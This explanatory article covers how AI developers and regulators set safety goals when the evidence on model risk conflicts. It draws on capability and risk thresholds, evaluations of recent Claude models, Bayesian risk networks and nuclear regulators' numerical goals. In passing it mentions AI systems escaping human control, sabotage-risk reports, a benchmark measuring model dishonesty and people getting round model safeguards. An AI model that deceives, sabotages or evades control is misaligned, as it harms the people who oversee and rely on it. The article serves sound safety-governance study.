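# Setting clear goals for AI safety programmes when the evidence on risk is contested

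## What a safety goal is and why the evidence conflicts

An AI safety goal is a stated condition that a safety programme aims to meet, written so that someone can later check whether the programme met it. The companies that build the most capable models, called frontier models, set most of these goals for themselves, mainly to limit severe harms such as biological weapons, large cyberattacks and AI systems that escape human control. Governments and outside evaluators also set some. They all need some idea of how dangerous a model is before they can choose a goal, but benchmarks, trials, surveys and field data often give conflicting evidence.

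They disagreed about Claude Opus 4.6, which the American company Anthropic released in February 2026. Anthropic wanted to know whether the model could do the whole job of one of its entry-level researchers, and whether it could substantially help a moderately resourced state to develop weapons of mass destruction. The *Claude Opus 4.6 system card*, the document of test results published with the model, reports that the model passed most of the automated tests of AI research. In one test it made low-level code run 427 times faster. Anthropic estimates that an expert would need about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold gain. The model was also the first Claude model to pass the lower thresholds on all six computational biology tasks in a set.

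A trial with people was more reassuring. PhD-level experts used the model to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and their protocols averaged 6.6 critical errors out of a possible 18. Anthropic's threshold for concern was fewer than 1.8. The final result of the staff survey was more reassuring still. Anthropic asked 16 of its technical staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tooling. Five thought this likely or already possible, but the count fell to zero after Anthropic followed up with them.

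Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had crossed neither of its thresholds, but called the case on research automation "more tenuous than for any previous model". METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, observed in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the conclusion on automation rested primarily on the 16 staff. A developer setting a goal on evidence like this could promise to keep its models under some test score, to add stronger safeguards at once, or to finish a better trial by the summer. Each of these kinds of promise fails in a different way.

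### Five forms of goal

A risk threshold defines the goal directly by the likelihood and severity of harm. Aviation regulators, for example, set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. They can do this because they have long records of flights and understand how aircraft fail. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the industry's own safety body, the Frontier Model Forum, points out that frontier AI has no such history.

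Most developers have therefore settled for capability thresholds, which are model abilities that call for stronger safeguards once reached. Anthropic, for example, has set one at the ability to fully automate an entry-level researcher's work. The programme aims to notice in time when a model crosses the threshold and to have the safeguards ready, not to reach the threshold itself.

The safeguard can itself be the goal. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. The word "sufficiently" leaves much to the company's judgement.

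A milestone is safety work that a programme commits to finishing by a stated date. In February 2026 Anthropic gave itself until 1 January 2027 to build an in-house method for finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal as complete on 6 October 2026.

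Finally, a developer can accept a duty to follow a procedure without promising any particular result. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before it is released to the public. An outsider with access could check that the review took place, but would find it harder to tell whether the review was good.

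Companies combine these forms in frontier safety frameworks, their published policies on how they assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR introduced the idea in 2023 and Anthropic published the first policy that September, with OpenAI and Google DeepMind following within months. Sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve had done so, nine of them with capability thresholds. Legislators then took up the practice. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that amendments signed in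 March 2026 replaced the Act's "safety and security protocol" with a "frontier AI framework", the Californian term. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that the state's Department of Financial Services will write the detailed rules and enforce them. In the European Union, the AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the European Commission can enforce from August 2026. Developers can show compliance by following the Act's voluntary Code of Practice, whose signatories undertake to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. OpenAI (2026) now publishes a separate Frontier Governance Framework for the Californian and European rules. All three regimes leave developers to choose their own thresholds, which makes the question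 of how to choose them more pressing.

### Proxies, precision and the grey zone

Nobody can observe the risk of a catastrophe that has not happened, so a goal that someone can check has to use a measurable proxy for that risk. The crudest proxy in use is the amount of computation used to train a model. The Frontier Model Forum recommends it only as a first filter, because better algorithms can make a small model dangerous. Capability is closer to risk but still indirect, because it leaves out who will use the model and what obstacles they will face.

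Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, borrowed two tests from the social sciences for judging such proxies. Validity is how well a measure reflects what it is meant to reflect, and reliability is how consistent its results are across evaluators and settings. A proxy can be reliable without being valid, in which case evaluators agree on a score that is a poor measure of the danger.

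Precise goals are prone to this. A goal is precise when checking whether it has been met takes little judgement, and it is usually a number on a named measure. One of Anthropic's tests consists of 45 hard problems from real software projects, with a threshold at half of them. Opus 4.6 solved 21.24 on average, so it was unambiguously below the threshold of 22.5. But on another test the same model did optimisation work that would take an expert an estimated 40 hours, and a near miss on 45 software problems does little to settle whether it could replace a researcher.

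A robust goal is worth meeting under any view that the evidence allows. Anthropic also set a goal of this kind, because ruling out its research-automation threshold required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It committed to writing a report on the risk of sabotage by every new frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. People who think Opus 4.6 crossed it get the analysis that the policy required at that point, while for those who disagree, the only loss is the effort of writing the report. Such a goal is less precise, because a company can publish the report on time and still argue badly in it.

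When judging whether a model has reached a threshold, a test that can rule out a dangerous ability can seldom also confirm it. Rule-out evidence usually comes from fairly easy tests, because a model that fails them surely cannot do the harder, real thing, though passing them proves little. Rule-in evidence shows that the model has the ability, and it requires a much more demanding test. Anthropic's long virology tasks, which bear on a lower threshold (help for people with only basic technical training), have a cutoff for each. A score under 50% rules the ability out, a score over 80% counts towards ruling it in, and a score in between means more evidence is needed. Opus 4.6 scored 79% on the influenza task and 90% on the one about a SARS-type coronavirus.

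A model is in the grey zone when it has passed the rule-out tests but nobody has good rule-in evidence, so no one can show convincingly that the risk is low or that it is high. Anthropic (2026) described its models' biological abilities this way when it announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI reached the same position on hacking in August 2026, when its forthcoming model Astra did well enough in early tests that the company could not rule out its "Critical" level (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI did not classify the model as Critical, but it paused any work with Astra that did not meet its tighter security rules. It compared this with the steps it took in June 2025, when its models were approaching the High level in biology.

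The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects to the grey zone. He argued in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1* that if a model passes every test for an ability, either we should presume it has the ability or the tests needed to be better. One reply, found in Anthropic's definitions, is that rule-out tests were easy by design and passing them was never meant to prove the ability. That is logically right, but it leaves the developer without strong evidence either way, which is roughly Mowshowitz's complaint.

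### Why the sources conflict

Results that seem to conflict often measure different things. The staff who said Opus 4.6 could not replace a junior colleague also put their own productivity gain from it at a median of 100%. These answers are compatible because the model was a very fast assistant that could not manage a week of ambiguous work by itself. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes results from a biology exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2, a model that Anthropic released in November 2026. 13 of 16 participants in one scenario said they could not have finished in the 16 hours without the model, yet no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The participants were judging how much labour the model saved, while the graders were judging whether the plan would work. Estimates of "uplift", meaning how much better people do with an AI system than with the other resources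 they have, also depend on the comparison. OpenAI's policy compares a novice's results with what the tools of 2021 allowed, while Anthropic used the tools of 2023.

Test results also depend on which version of the model was tested. Developers save many snapshots of a model during training. For Opus 4.6's automated biology tests, Anthropic reported the best score of any snapshot, while the trial participants used a single earlier one. The company compared automated scores and concluded that the two were about equally capable. METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. The software around the model matters too. The 427-fold speed-up came from an experimental set-up, while the standard one produced a 190-fold speed-up.

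Results can also conflict because they come from different generations of models. A benchmark can be run before a model is released, but a laboratory trial takes so long that, in Anthropic's experience, more powerful models are available by the time it ends. A reassuring trial result and a worrying benchmark result may therefore both be correct for the models tested.

Each method also has its own errors. Test scores come out too high if the answers were in the training data, and too low if testers do not bring out the model's full ability. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for doing this. Trials are small, and their conditions change from one to the next. Experts with Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than an earlier group with the older Opus 4.5 (6.6 against 5.6), but they had three days instead of four, which may explain the difference.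 Survey results depend on how people read the question. Anthropic says that the five respondents who first answered yes had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or became more pessimistic on reflection. That may well be true, but Anthropic describes following up only with those five, and rechecking only the yes answers can only lower their number.

The parties also have different interests. A finding that a model has crossed a threshold can cost its developer money and delay its work, yet Anthropic ran most of the Opus 4.6 evaluations itself, and its chief executive and one other officer made the final decision. Its survey respondents were employees. Outside evaluators are freer to deliver bad news but depend on the company for access. In November 2026 Anthropic said that its internal use of Mythos 5.2 was not doubling its rate of AI progress. METR had just estimated the acceleration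 inside the company at 1.88 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and Mowshowitz accused Anthropic of motivated reasoning. The accusation is hard to assess, partly because METR's figure was for a slightly later internal model. Having a stake in a result does not make the result wrong, but it is a good reason to ask for the evidence and reasoning behind it.

### Disputes about facts and disputes about tolerance

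More data would narrow METR's interval but would not end the argument. In 32 of 100 re-runs of the estimate, the acceleration came out at 2 or more. Suppose everyone accepted 32% as the chance that Anthropic had already crossed its line. Mowshowitz holds that a company that cannot rule out having crossed must act as if it has. Someone else might accept a one-in-three chance of being late with the safeguards if they are expensive and the harm is uncertain. The two would agree on the facts but differ in risk tolerance, the most risk that a person or organisation will accept, and no experiment can resolve that difference.

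The same goes for how much harm counts as a catastrophe. Anthropic's first policy gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples, and Kasirzadeh objected that such thresholds lacked a rigorous justification. Better measurement could supply part of that justification, for instance by showing how likely losses on that scale are. The choice of threshold also depends on whose losses count and what benefits people would give up to avoid them, which is why the Frontier Model Forum wants risk thresholds to come from a discussion that includes people other than developers.

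In practice the two sorts of dispute are mixed together. "The evidence is insufficient" can mean that the data are noisy, or that the speaker wants near-certainty before anyone takes on a burden. One way to separate the two is to ask each side, before the next study, what result would change its mind. Mowshowitz, for example, asked Anthropic what higher number would have triggered its biology threshold. If both sides name the same number, their dispute is factual and a study may settle it. If they name different numbers, they may disagree about what the measure means or about how much risk to run, and more research can help only with the first.

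## Goals derived from risk calculations

A developer can separate disputes about how large a risk is from disputes about how much risk is acceptable by writing down a limit before anyone estimates the risk. Anyone who objects to the outcome then has to say whether they reject the limit or the estimate. In American aviation, for instance, the limit for catastrophic failure is one in a billion per flight-hour.

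*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) asks whether AI companies could work the same way. It concludes that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. A risk threshold concerns the harm itself and uses the same unit for every danger, so a company can see whether it is tolerating far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons. Setting the threshold in advance also makes it harder for the company to decide later that whatever risk it finds is acceptable. But estimating risk is far less certain than measuring what a model can do. The paper therefore recommends that companies state a risk threshold, use it to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model.

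### From a tolerable harm to a working threshold

Deriving a limit from a risk calculation starts with specifying which harm counts, over what period and through what chain of causes. These choices affect the limit. A period of 12 months suits a company's planning but misses a weapons project that takes several years. Deaths are closer to what people care about, but the number of terrorist groups that acquire a weapon is easier to estimate. Where AI adds to an existing danger, Koessler and colleagues would usually count only the increase, in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

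The next step is to build a risk model, which sets out the path from the AI system's capabilities to the harm. For a biological attack, the stages might be forming the idea, then acquiring, growing, formulating and releasing the agent. Assessors estimate how likely an attacker is to get through each stage, with and without the AI system. They can then work backwards from the risk limit to find the capability threshold, the level of ability at which the total risk would exceed that limit. They can use the same calculation to work out how much of the added risk a safeguard would have to remove.

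An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose attackers make two serious attempts a year at some kind of attack, and each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success without AI. The expected number of successes is 2 × 0.005 = 0.01 a year, or one a century. A developer decides that its model may add at most 0.001 expected successes a year, or one every thousand years. If the model multiplies an attacker's chance of success by *m*, it adds 0.01 × (*m* − 1) expected successes a year. That reaches 0.001 when *m* is 1.1, so the model may raise the chance of success per attempt from 0.5% to at most 0.55%.

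Suppose *m* is 1.05 according to source A and 2 according to source B. The developer is considering a safeguard that would remove 90% of the uplift.

| | Multiplier | Extra successes a year, no safeguard | Extra successes a year, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | 1.05 | 0.0005 (passes) | 0.00005 (passes) |
| Source B | 2 | 0.01 (fails) | 0.001 (just passes) |

With the safeguard, the model meets the tolerance whether A or B is right, so the developer can act before anyone settles the dispute. Otherwise, the decision depends entirely on which source is right. "Remove at least 90% of the uplift" is therefore a robust goal in the sense defined earlier, at least with respect to the disagreement between A and B.

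The result is less robust to errors elsewhere in the calculation. On source B's view, the safeguard only just meets the limit. It would fail if there were four attempts a year instead of two, or if the true multiplier were 3, which would require a safeguard that removes 95%. The formula also assumes that the model does not lead more people to make an attempt. The 90% figure is an estimate too, and someone has to defend it by testing the safeguard against people trying to get round it.

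The derived threshold is also too fine to measure directly, because success is so rare in the example that no trial of realistic size could tell a multiplier of 1.05 from one of 1.1 (a later section covers these trials). The developer would have to replace "a 10% improvement" with something testers can observe, such as the ability to guide a novice through one difficult stage of the work. That brings back some of the judgement the calculation was supposed to replace, but the calculation is still useful because the developer now has to explain why that ability corresponds to that much risk. In 2024 Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether an ability could lead to a large harm and seldom asked how likely the harm was. They warn that this can make capability thresholds too strict, since other obstacles may stop the harm.

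The source of the 0.001 remains unexplained. Some regulators in other industries have set limits by looking at risks people already accept, such as driving, or by weighing costs against benefits, but most seem to have copied one another. Many use the same limit for an individual's risk of death, one in a million a year. They agree much less about large accidents. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the yearly probability regulators accept ranges from one in a million, for transporting dangerous substances in Britain, to one in 100 billion, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. Dutch nuclear regulators add an aversion to large accidents by requiring an accident with ten times as many deaths to be a hundred times less likely.

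Copying another industry's risk limits may not work for AI, because AI's benefits could be unlike those of any other industry. Weighing harms against benefits is hard for the same reason. Maritime regulators used aviation data to work out how much benefit should offset one expected death, and they measured benefit by airlines' revenue. An AI company's revenue would leave out much of the value of any scientific advances that its models make possible.

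Many industries set two limits on risk instead of one. Risk above the upper limit is unacceptable, whatever it would cost to reduce. Between the two limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. A developer with figures from sources A and B might therefore still need to add the safeguard to a model that passed on A's figure, if the safeguard were cheap.

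### Entering a disputed estimate as a range

In the example, the developer has to ask whether A or B is right. It could instead keep both figures in the calculation and give each a weight. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose doing this with Bayesian networks. Their group at the University of California, Berkeley had reviewed the cyber thresholds in companies' frameworks and found that they relied too much on yes-or-no cut-offs, which treat a model just below the line as safe and one just above it as dangerous.

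A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached. Each node is a variable with several possible states, whose probabilities add up to one. For example, a node might represent the quality of the attack code that an AI system writes, with "expert-level" as one of its states. An arrow from one node to another means that the first affects the second. For every node with incoming arrows, the analyst specifies the probability of each state given each combination of states in the nodes that feed into it. Software then uses the whole diagram to calculate probabilities for the final node, for instance that the risk is low, medium, high or intolerable. When new evidence changes one node, the software recalculates the others.

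Disputed inputs enter the network as probability distributions. Each expert gives a range of values with a probability for each, and the analyst combines their answers into one distribution (a later section covers the methods for doing this). The analyst also decides how many observations the combined opinion should count as. Suppose experts think that 10% of a certain kind of phishing message will succeed, and the analyst counts this as 20 observations, 2 of them successes. If a field test then finds 30 successes in 100, the updated estimate is 32 in 120, or about 27%. Had the analyst counted the opinion as 200 observations, the same test would have moved the estimate only to about 17%. The estimate still depends on judgement, but the network shows how much of it rests on the experts and how much on the data.

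The same approach makes the dispute between sources A and B more precise. If *p* is the probability that B is right, the expected number of extra successes without a safeguard is 0.0005 × (1 − *p*) + 0.01 × *p*. This is below 0.001 only if *p* is below about 5%. A developer who wants to release the model without the safeguard therefore has to defend at least 95% confidence in source A, which is much more specific than claiming that the evidence is mixed.

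But suppose the developer does defend it, and puts *p* at 4%. The average is then 0.00088 and the model passes, although there is still a one-in-25 chance that the true figure is ten times the limit. Whether that chance is acceptable depends on what the tolerance applies to, the average or the bad case, and the developer should have specified this when it set the limit.

Jackson and colleagues illustrate the approach with phishing, where messages trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files. They cite an experiment in which a fully automated AI system got 54% of its targets to click, as many as human experts did, compared with 12% for traditional phishing. In the same experiment, the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of phishing messages without a false alarm. A sample diagram links nodes such as the AI system's command of language and the quality of email filters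 to a final node, which represents whether an employee opens a malicious message.

The example does not produce a risk figure, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that no standard method yet exists for turning test results into probabilities for a network. The data are also a problem, since security firms that report on phishing may overstate a threat they sell protection against. Nobody can check the finished network against past cases of intolerable AI risk, because there is no record of such cases. The group instead proposes indirect checks, such as whether the diagram matches what is known about how attacks proceed and whether it would have predicted recent incidents.

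Analysts have used these networks for other rare accidents, including ship collisions and chain reactions of failures in chemical plants, so the lack of past AI disasters does not rule out using them for AI. Even a rough network can show which input affects the result most, and so which study to fund next. There is much less reason so far to trust the final probability a network produces.

### How American nuclear regulators set a numerical goal

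The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted numerical safety goals after a long public argument about whether the numbers were credible. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in 2025, Congress required "adequate protection" of the public in 1954 but did not define it. For two decades, regulators relied on cautious assumptions and several layers of protection, without directly asking how safe was safe enough or quantifying the remaining risk.

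The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 supplied the first method for doing so. Its analysts broke accidents down into chains of failures, estimated the probability of each link and combined them, much as a risk model for AI would. They put the chance of a core meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Critics disputed the figures, and the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In 1978 the group reported that the method was sound and that the NRC should use it more. It could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it found that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. In January 1979 the NRC announced that it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall risk reliable. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down.

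In May 1979 the advisory committee on reactor safety recommended that the NRC consider setting numerical goals. The committee accepted that the risks were hard to quantify and that engineering judgement would often be the main or only basis for a decision, but it thought such judgements needed a yardstick.

The committee's trial proposal of 1980 gave two numbers for each kind of risk, a limit that no plant should exceed and a lower level to aim for. For large-scale melting of fuel, the goal was one in 10,000 per reactor-year. The committee doubted that anyone could show with great confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than this, because of complications such as earthquakes and sabotage. It therefore proposed a separate limit on the chance of a large release of radioactivity once the fuel had melted. A plant could not rely on a very low probability of meltdown that nobody could defend,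 and would need a second barrier instead. The safeguard in the invented example similarly limits the harm if the worrying estimate turns out to be right.

The NRC issued a trial policy in 1983 and a final policy statement in 1986, which set what became known as the 0.1% rule. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. At the time, accidents killed about 5 in every 10,000 Americans a year, so the first limit came to about 5 in 10 million. The cancer limit came to about 2 in a million.

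The rule avoids putting a price on a life by comparing the plant's risks with those people already live with. But the 0.1% figure does not come from a calculation, and many industry commenters had wanted 1%. The rule also covers only deaths, so it leaves out the loss of farmland or water supplies, which the advisory committee had discussed in 1980 without finding a defensible limit. Like an AI developer's tolerance, the rule depends on someone choosing what to count and how much of it to accept.

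In its policy statement, the NRC told its staff to compare the goals with the mean of the range of estimates. A small chance of a very bad result raises the mean, so uncertainty alone does not make a plant look safer. The NRC also asked the staff to take account of the uncertainties and to say how much confidence the results deserved. It kept the layers of protection, whatever the calculations showed. It left sabotage out of the goals because there was no basis for measuring the risk. This exclusion matters for AI because many of the harms in companies' frameworks depend on people who intend them. Engineers can estimate how often a pump fails from records of pumps, but there is much less evidence for an estimate such as "two serious attempts a year".

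The NRC also limited what the goals could decide. *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2001), a paper from the head of the NRC's staff, describes the policy statement as an influence on regulation and not a regulation itself. It mainly affected the guidelines for deciding when to demand improvements to existing plants. The NRC used the goals chiefly to judge whether its own rules were strict enough, and did not use them to approve or reject individual plants. For everyday work, the staff came to rely on a simpler measure, the estimated frequency of damage to the reactor core. This measure stands in for the 0.1% rule roughly as a capability threshold stands in for a risk threshold.

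Critics continued to attack the calculations behind the goals. The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS, 2019), an American advocacy group, compared two plants in Tennessee with the same design and owner. Analysts first calculated that one was about 13 times as likely to have an accident as the other, then revised the ratio to two. Such a large change suggests that much of the original gap came from the analysis rather than the plants. UCS also pointed to a backup shutdown system that had proved much less reliable in use than estimated. If reactor analysts can be this wrong after decades of operating experience, the corresponding estimates for AI could be much worse. The NRC's example still supports a modest use of such numbers, as benchmarks alongside physical barriers that do not depend on them.

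### How far AI developers state a tolerance

AI companies have hardly begun to use numbers even in this limited way. In a study for SaferAI, which assesses AI companies' risk management, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria (*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). They based the criteria on practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and grouped them into four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. Companies could score from 0%, for no mention, to 100% on each criterion. One researcher initially scored the first three areas and another scored governance, then two more reviewed all the scores for consistency.

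Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Scores for defining a risk tolerance were lower, at 22% for Meta, 16% for OpenAI, 13% for xAI and below 10% for each of the other nine companies.

Most companies describe the harms they want to prevent. Meta did best on this, with 75%, because it lists catastrophic outcomes for each type of risk. xAI gives figures, more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but only for misuse and not for loss of control over a model. OpenAI defines severe harm as at least thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But none of the twelve companies says how probable such a harm would have to be before it became unacceptable, or describes a process for choosing its tolerance.

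The later steps of the derivation are mostly missing as well. No company showed in advance that its capability thresholds and the safeguards attached to them would keep the risk below a stated tolerance. None committed to a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as that fewer than 1% of attempts to get round them may succeed. A few capability thresholds do contain numbers. OpenAI's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Another, which Jackson and colleagues found in the policy of the start-up Magic, refers to a tenfold fall in the cost of certain cyberattacks. These figures make the thresholds easier to check, but they do not measure how much risk a model at the threshold would pose.

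Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings have limits. The ratings cover only what companies have written, so a careful company that publishes little scores badly. They also record only whether a commitment exists, regardless of its quality. SaferAI helped to write the framework of one of the companies rated, G42, which came third. The rating of Anthropic is for its May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. Still, it takes little judgement to establish that no probability is stated in any of the twelve public documents, so that finding is more reliable than the exact percentages.

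Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best existing practice on every criterion. It would score 75% on governance but only 39% on risk analysis, the area that includes tolerances. They suggest that companies could improve their governance by borrowing existing methods, while good methods for analysing AI risk may still have to be invented. The lack of good methods may excuse poor estimates of risk, but it is a weaker excuse for not stating a tolerance, which requires a decision more than a method.

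The European Union's Code of Practice requires more of its signatories. For each serious risk they identify, they must set and justify criteria for accepting it, and go ahead with a model only if the risks are acceptable. The criteria are usually the measurable tiers described in the previous section. These must refer to the model's capabilities and may also include estimates of risk, so a company can comply without stating a probability. But it must apply the criteria with an "appropriate" safety margin, for which the Code gives no figure. The margin has to allow for gains in capability after the assessment, for tests that failed to bring out the model's full ability and for people getting round the safeguards. In the invented example, the safeguard that removes 90% of the uplift leaves no margin on source B's view. To stay at half its limit, a developer would need to remove 95%.

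A tolerance for added risk also depends on what the company compares its model with. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that developers use human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own last model or their competitors' models. The last two baselines change as new models are released. Suppose each new model in the example adds 0.0009 expected successes a year compared with the one before. Every model passes, but after ten of them the total increase is 0.009, nine times what the developer said it would tolerate. Stelling and colleagues found that both OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks, in the versions they rated, had clauses allowing the company to take account of competitors' weaker safeguards when judging its own. A fixed baseline, such as the risk without any AI system, would prevent this drift, but it might also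 require a company to hold back a model that adds little to what its rivals already offer.

### False precision and hidden guesses

Many people object that probabilities like these are too poorly grounded to guide policy. Koessler and colleagues regard this as the main argument against risk thresholds, and they largely accept it. There are few past incidents to learn from, so estimates have to come from models and expert judgement. Nobody has a good understanding of why AI systems fail. The information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might misuse them. In the invented example, the developer could study the multiplier but would have to guess the number of attempts.

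A company also has an interest in estimating the risk as low if a low estimate lets it release a model. The uncertainty makes such an estimate easier to produce, and Koessler and colleagues warn that the figure would come with "an added veneer of plausibility". They suggest asking separate assessors to estimate separate stages of an attack, so that no single assessor controls the total. Regulators could also check the company's estimates or make their own.

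They answer the broader objection by arguing that companies already decide implicitly how much risk is acceptable whenever they release a model. Capability thresholds also contain implicit guesses about risk. A company that tightens its safeguards once a model gives novices "meaningful uplift" has assumed something about how many novices would try to do harm and how often they would succeed. Nobody can correct those assumptions if the company never writes them down. Stelling and colleagues add that stating a risk tolerance lets others see when a company later relaxes its standards.

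This is a good reason to state the tolerance but a weaker one to rely on the estimate, because a tolerance is a choice and does not need evidence in the way an estimate does. A published figure of 0.0005 may be just as wrong as an unstated guess, but more people will mistake it for a measurement. The dispute over the Reactor Safety Study was partly about this problem, and the Lewis group kept the method but distrusted the overall risk estimate. Koessler and colleagues take a similar position on AI. For now, they would treat an estimate above the limit as grounds for a report to the board or the regulator, or for another round of tests, but not as the sole basis for a decision.

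They would also prefer regulators to set the limit, since the people at risk are mostly outside the company. Jackson and colleagues similarly point out that the people at risk from cyberattacks did not choose that risk and have little influence over those who control it. Better probability estimates would not give them a choice or more influence.

Even a rough calculation can show when a dispute matters. In the invented example, the disagreement between sources A and B about uplift affects whether the model passes only if the number of successful attacks without AI is between about 0.001 and 0.02 a year. Above that range the model fails even with A's figure, and below it the model passes even with B's. A developer that could find out which range the number falls in might not need to settle the disagreement.

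## Test scores as targets

Developers that use capability thresholds mostly rely on test scores to tell when a model has reached one. The ability in question, such as helping a novice to make a weapon, is usually too dangerous or too slow to test directly, so the developer picks a safe proxy task that a model would probably have to master first. The developer then sets a cut-off score and commits to a response, such as adding safeguards or delaying the release, if a model reaches that score.

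The cut-off has to be lower than the score that would worry the developer. Suppose that a model scoring 80% on a test would be dangerous, that scores rise by about 10 points between rounds of testing, and that users get another 10 points out of a released model by finding better prompts and tools. The cut-off then has to be 60%, because a model that scores 61% today could pass 80% before anyone tests again. Google DeepMind calls such cut-offs alert thresholds. Its model Gemini 2.5 Pro reached one for cyberattacks in 2025, and the company responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards.

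All of this depends on good tests. The American funder Open Philanthropy invited grant proposals for better ones because it thought capability evaluations were "not on track for the role they are expected to play".

### Numerical limits and worded thresholds

xAI, which makes the Grok models, has gone further than its competitors in putting benchmark numbers into its policy. Under its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, for example about biological weapons, before xAI will deploy it. It must also give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a public benchmark that puts models under pressure to contradict what they otherwise state as true.

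OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe their thresholds in words. A model reaches OpenAI's High level in biology if it can give people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Google DeepMind's nearest equivalent if its help to actors with low to medium resources adds expected harm on a severe scale. Both companies use numerical tests as evidence of whether a model has reached the threshold, but they can change the tests without changing the policy.

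Anyone with access to a Grok model and the same questions could check xAI's limits in a day or so. It is much harder to say how the limits relate to risk. Someone building a weapon might need only a few answers, and a model that was dishonest in 49% of the test cases would pass. The limit on restricted questions is also narrower than the standard that Stelling and colleagues looked for and did not find, which would cap the success rate of people trying to get round the safeguards. The thresholds expressed in words describe the danger itself, but the company has to decide what counts as "meaningful" help, and may not do so until it has a finished model it wants to release.

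### Why scores mislead

A model can fail a test because the tester did not try hard enough. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a blog post from 2024, infers from Anthropic's documents that the British government's AI safety institute had only shallow access to that model before its release. An evaluator with shallow access may miss a dangerous ability that users later find, since users have far more time and will have better techniques. Google DeepMind had let its outside testers turn down or switch off the safety filters, which makes a model's failure on a test more informative.

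Success on a test can mislead too, because tests usually consist of tidy problems that a computer can mark. In 2025 METR tested an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from open-source software projects. Its code passed the automated tests 38% of the time, but METR found none of the passing code good enough to merge unchanged. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the size of that gap is out of date. But automated tests still check whether code works and skip much of what a human reviewer would object to.

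Tests also become less informative as models approach the highest achievable score, a problem researchers call saturation. The newsletter Understanding AI illustrates this with MMLU, a set of exam questions published in 2020. GPT-2 scored 32.4%, not much better than the 25% expected from guessing, and GPT-3 scored 43.9%. GPT-4 reached 86.4%, but its successors GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 scored only 88.7% and 90.2%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%. A saturated test cannot rule out a dangerous ability, because every new model passes, and it cannot distinguish a slightly better model from a far better one. Harder tests postpone the problem, but they take more time and money to build. METR reported in November 2026 that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and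 colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

METR's own best-known measure, the time horizon, illustrates the difficulty. It is the length of task, in hours of work for a human expert, that a model completes half the time. For Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The interval is wide mainly because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. Suppose a developer had promised stronger safeguards at 40 hours, a working week. The central estimate is well below that cut-off, but the top of the interval is well above it. If the cut-off were 10 hours, the central estimate would be above it, but someone who wanted to avoid the safeguards could point to the lower end of the interval.

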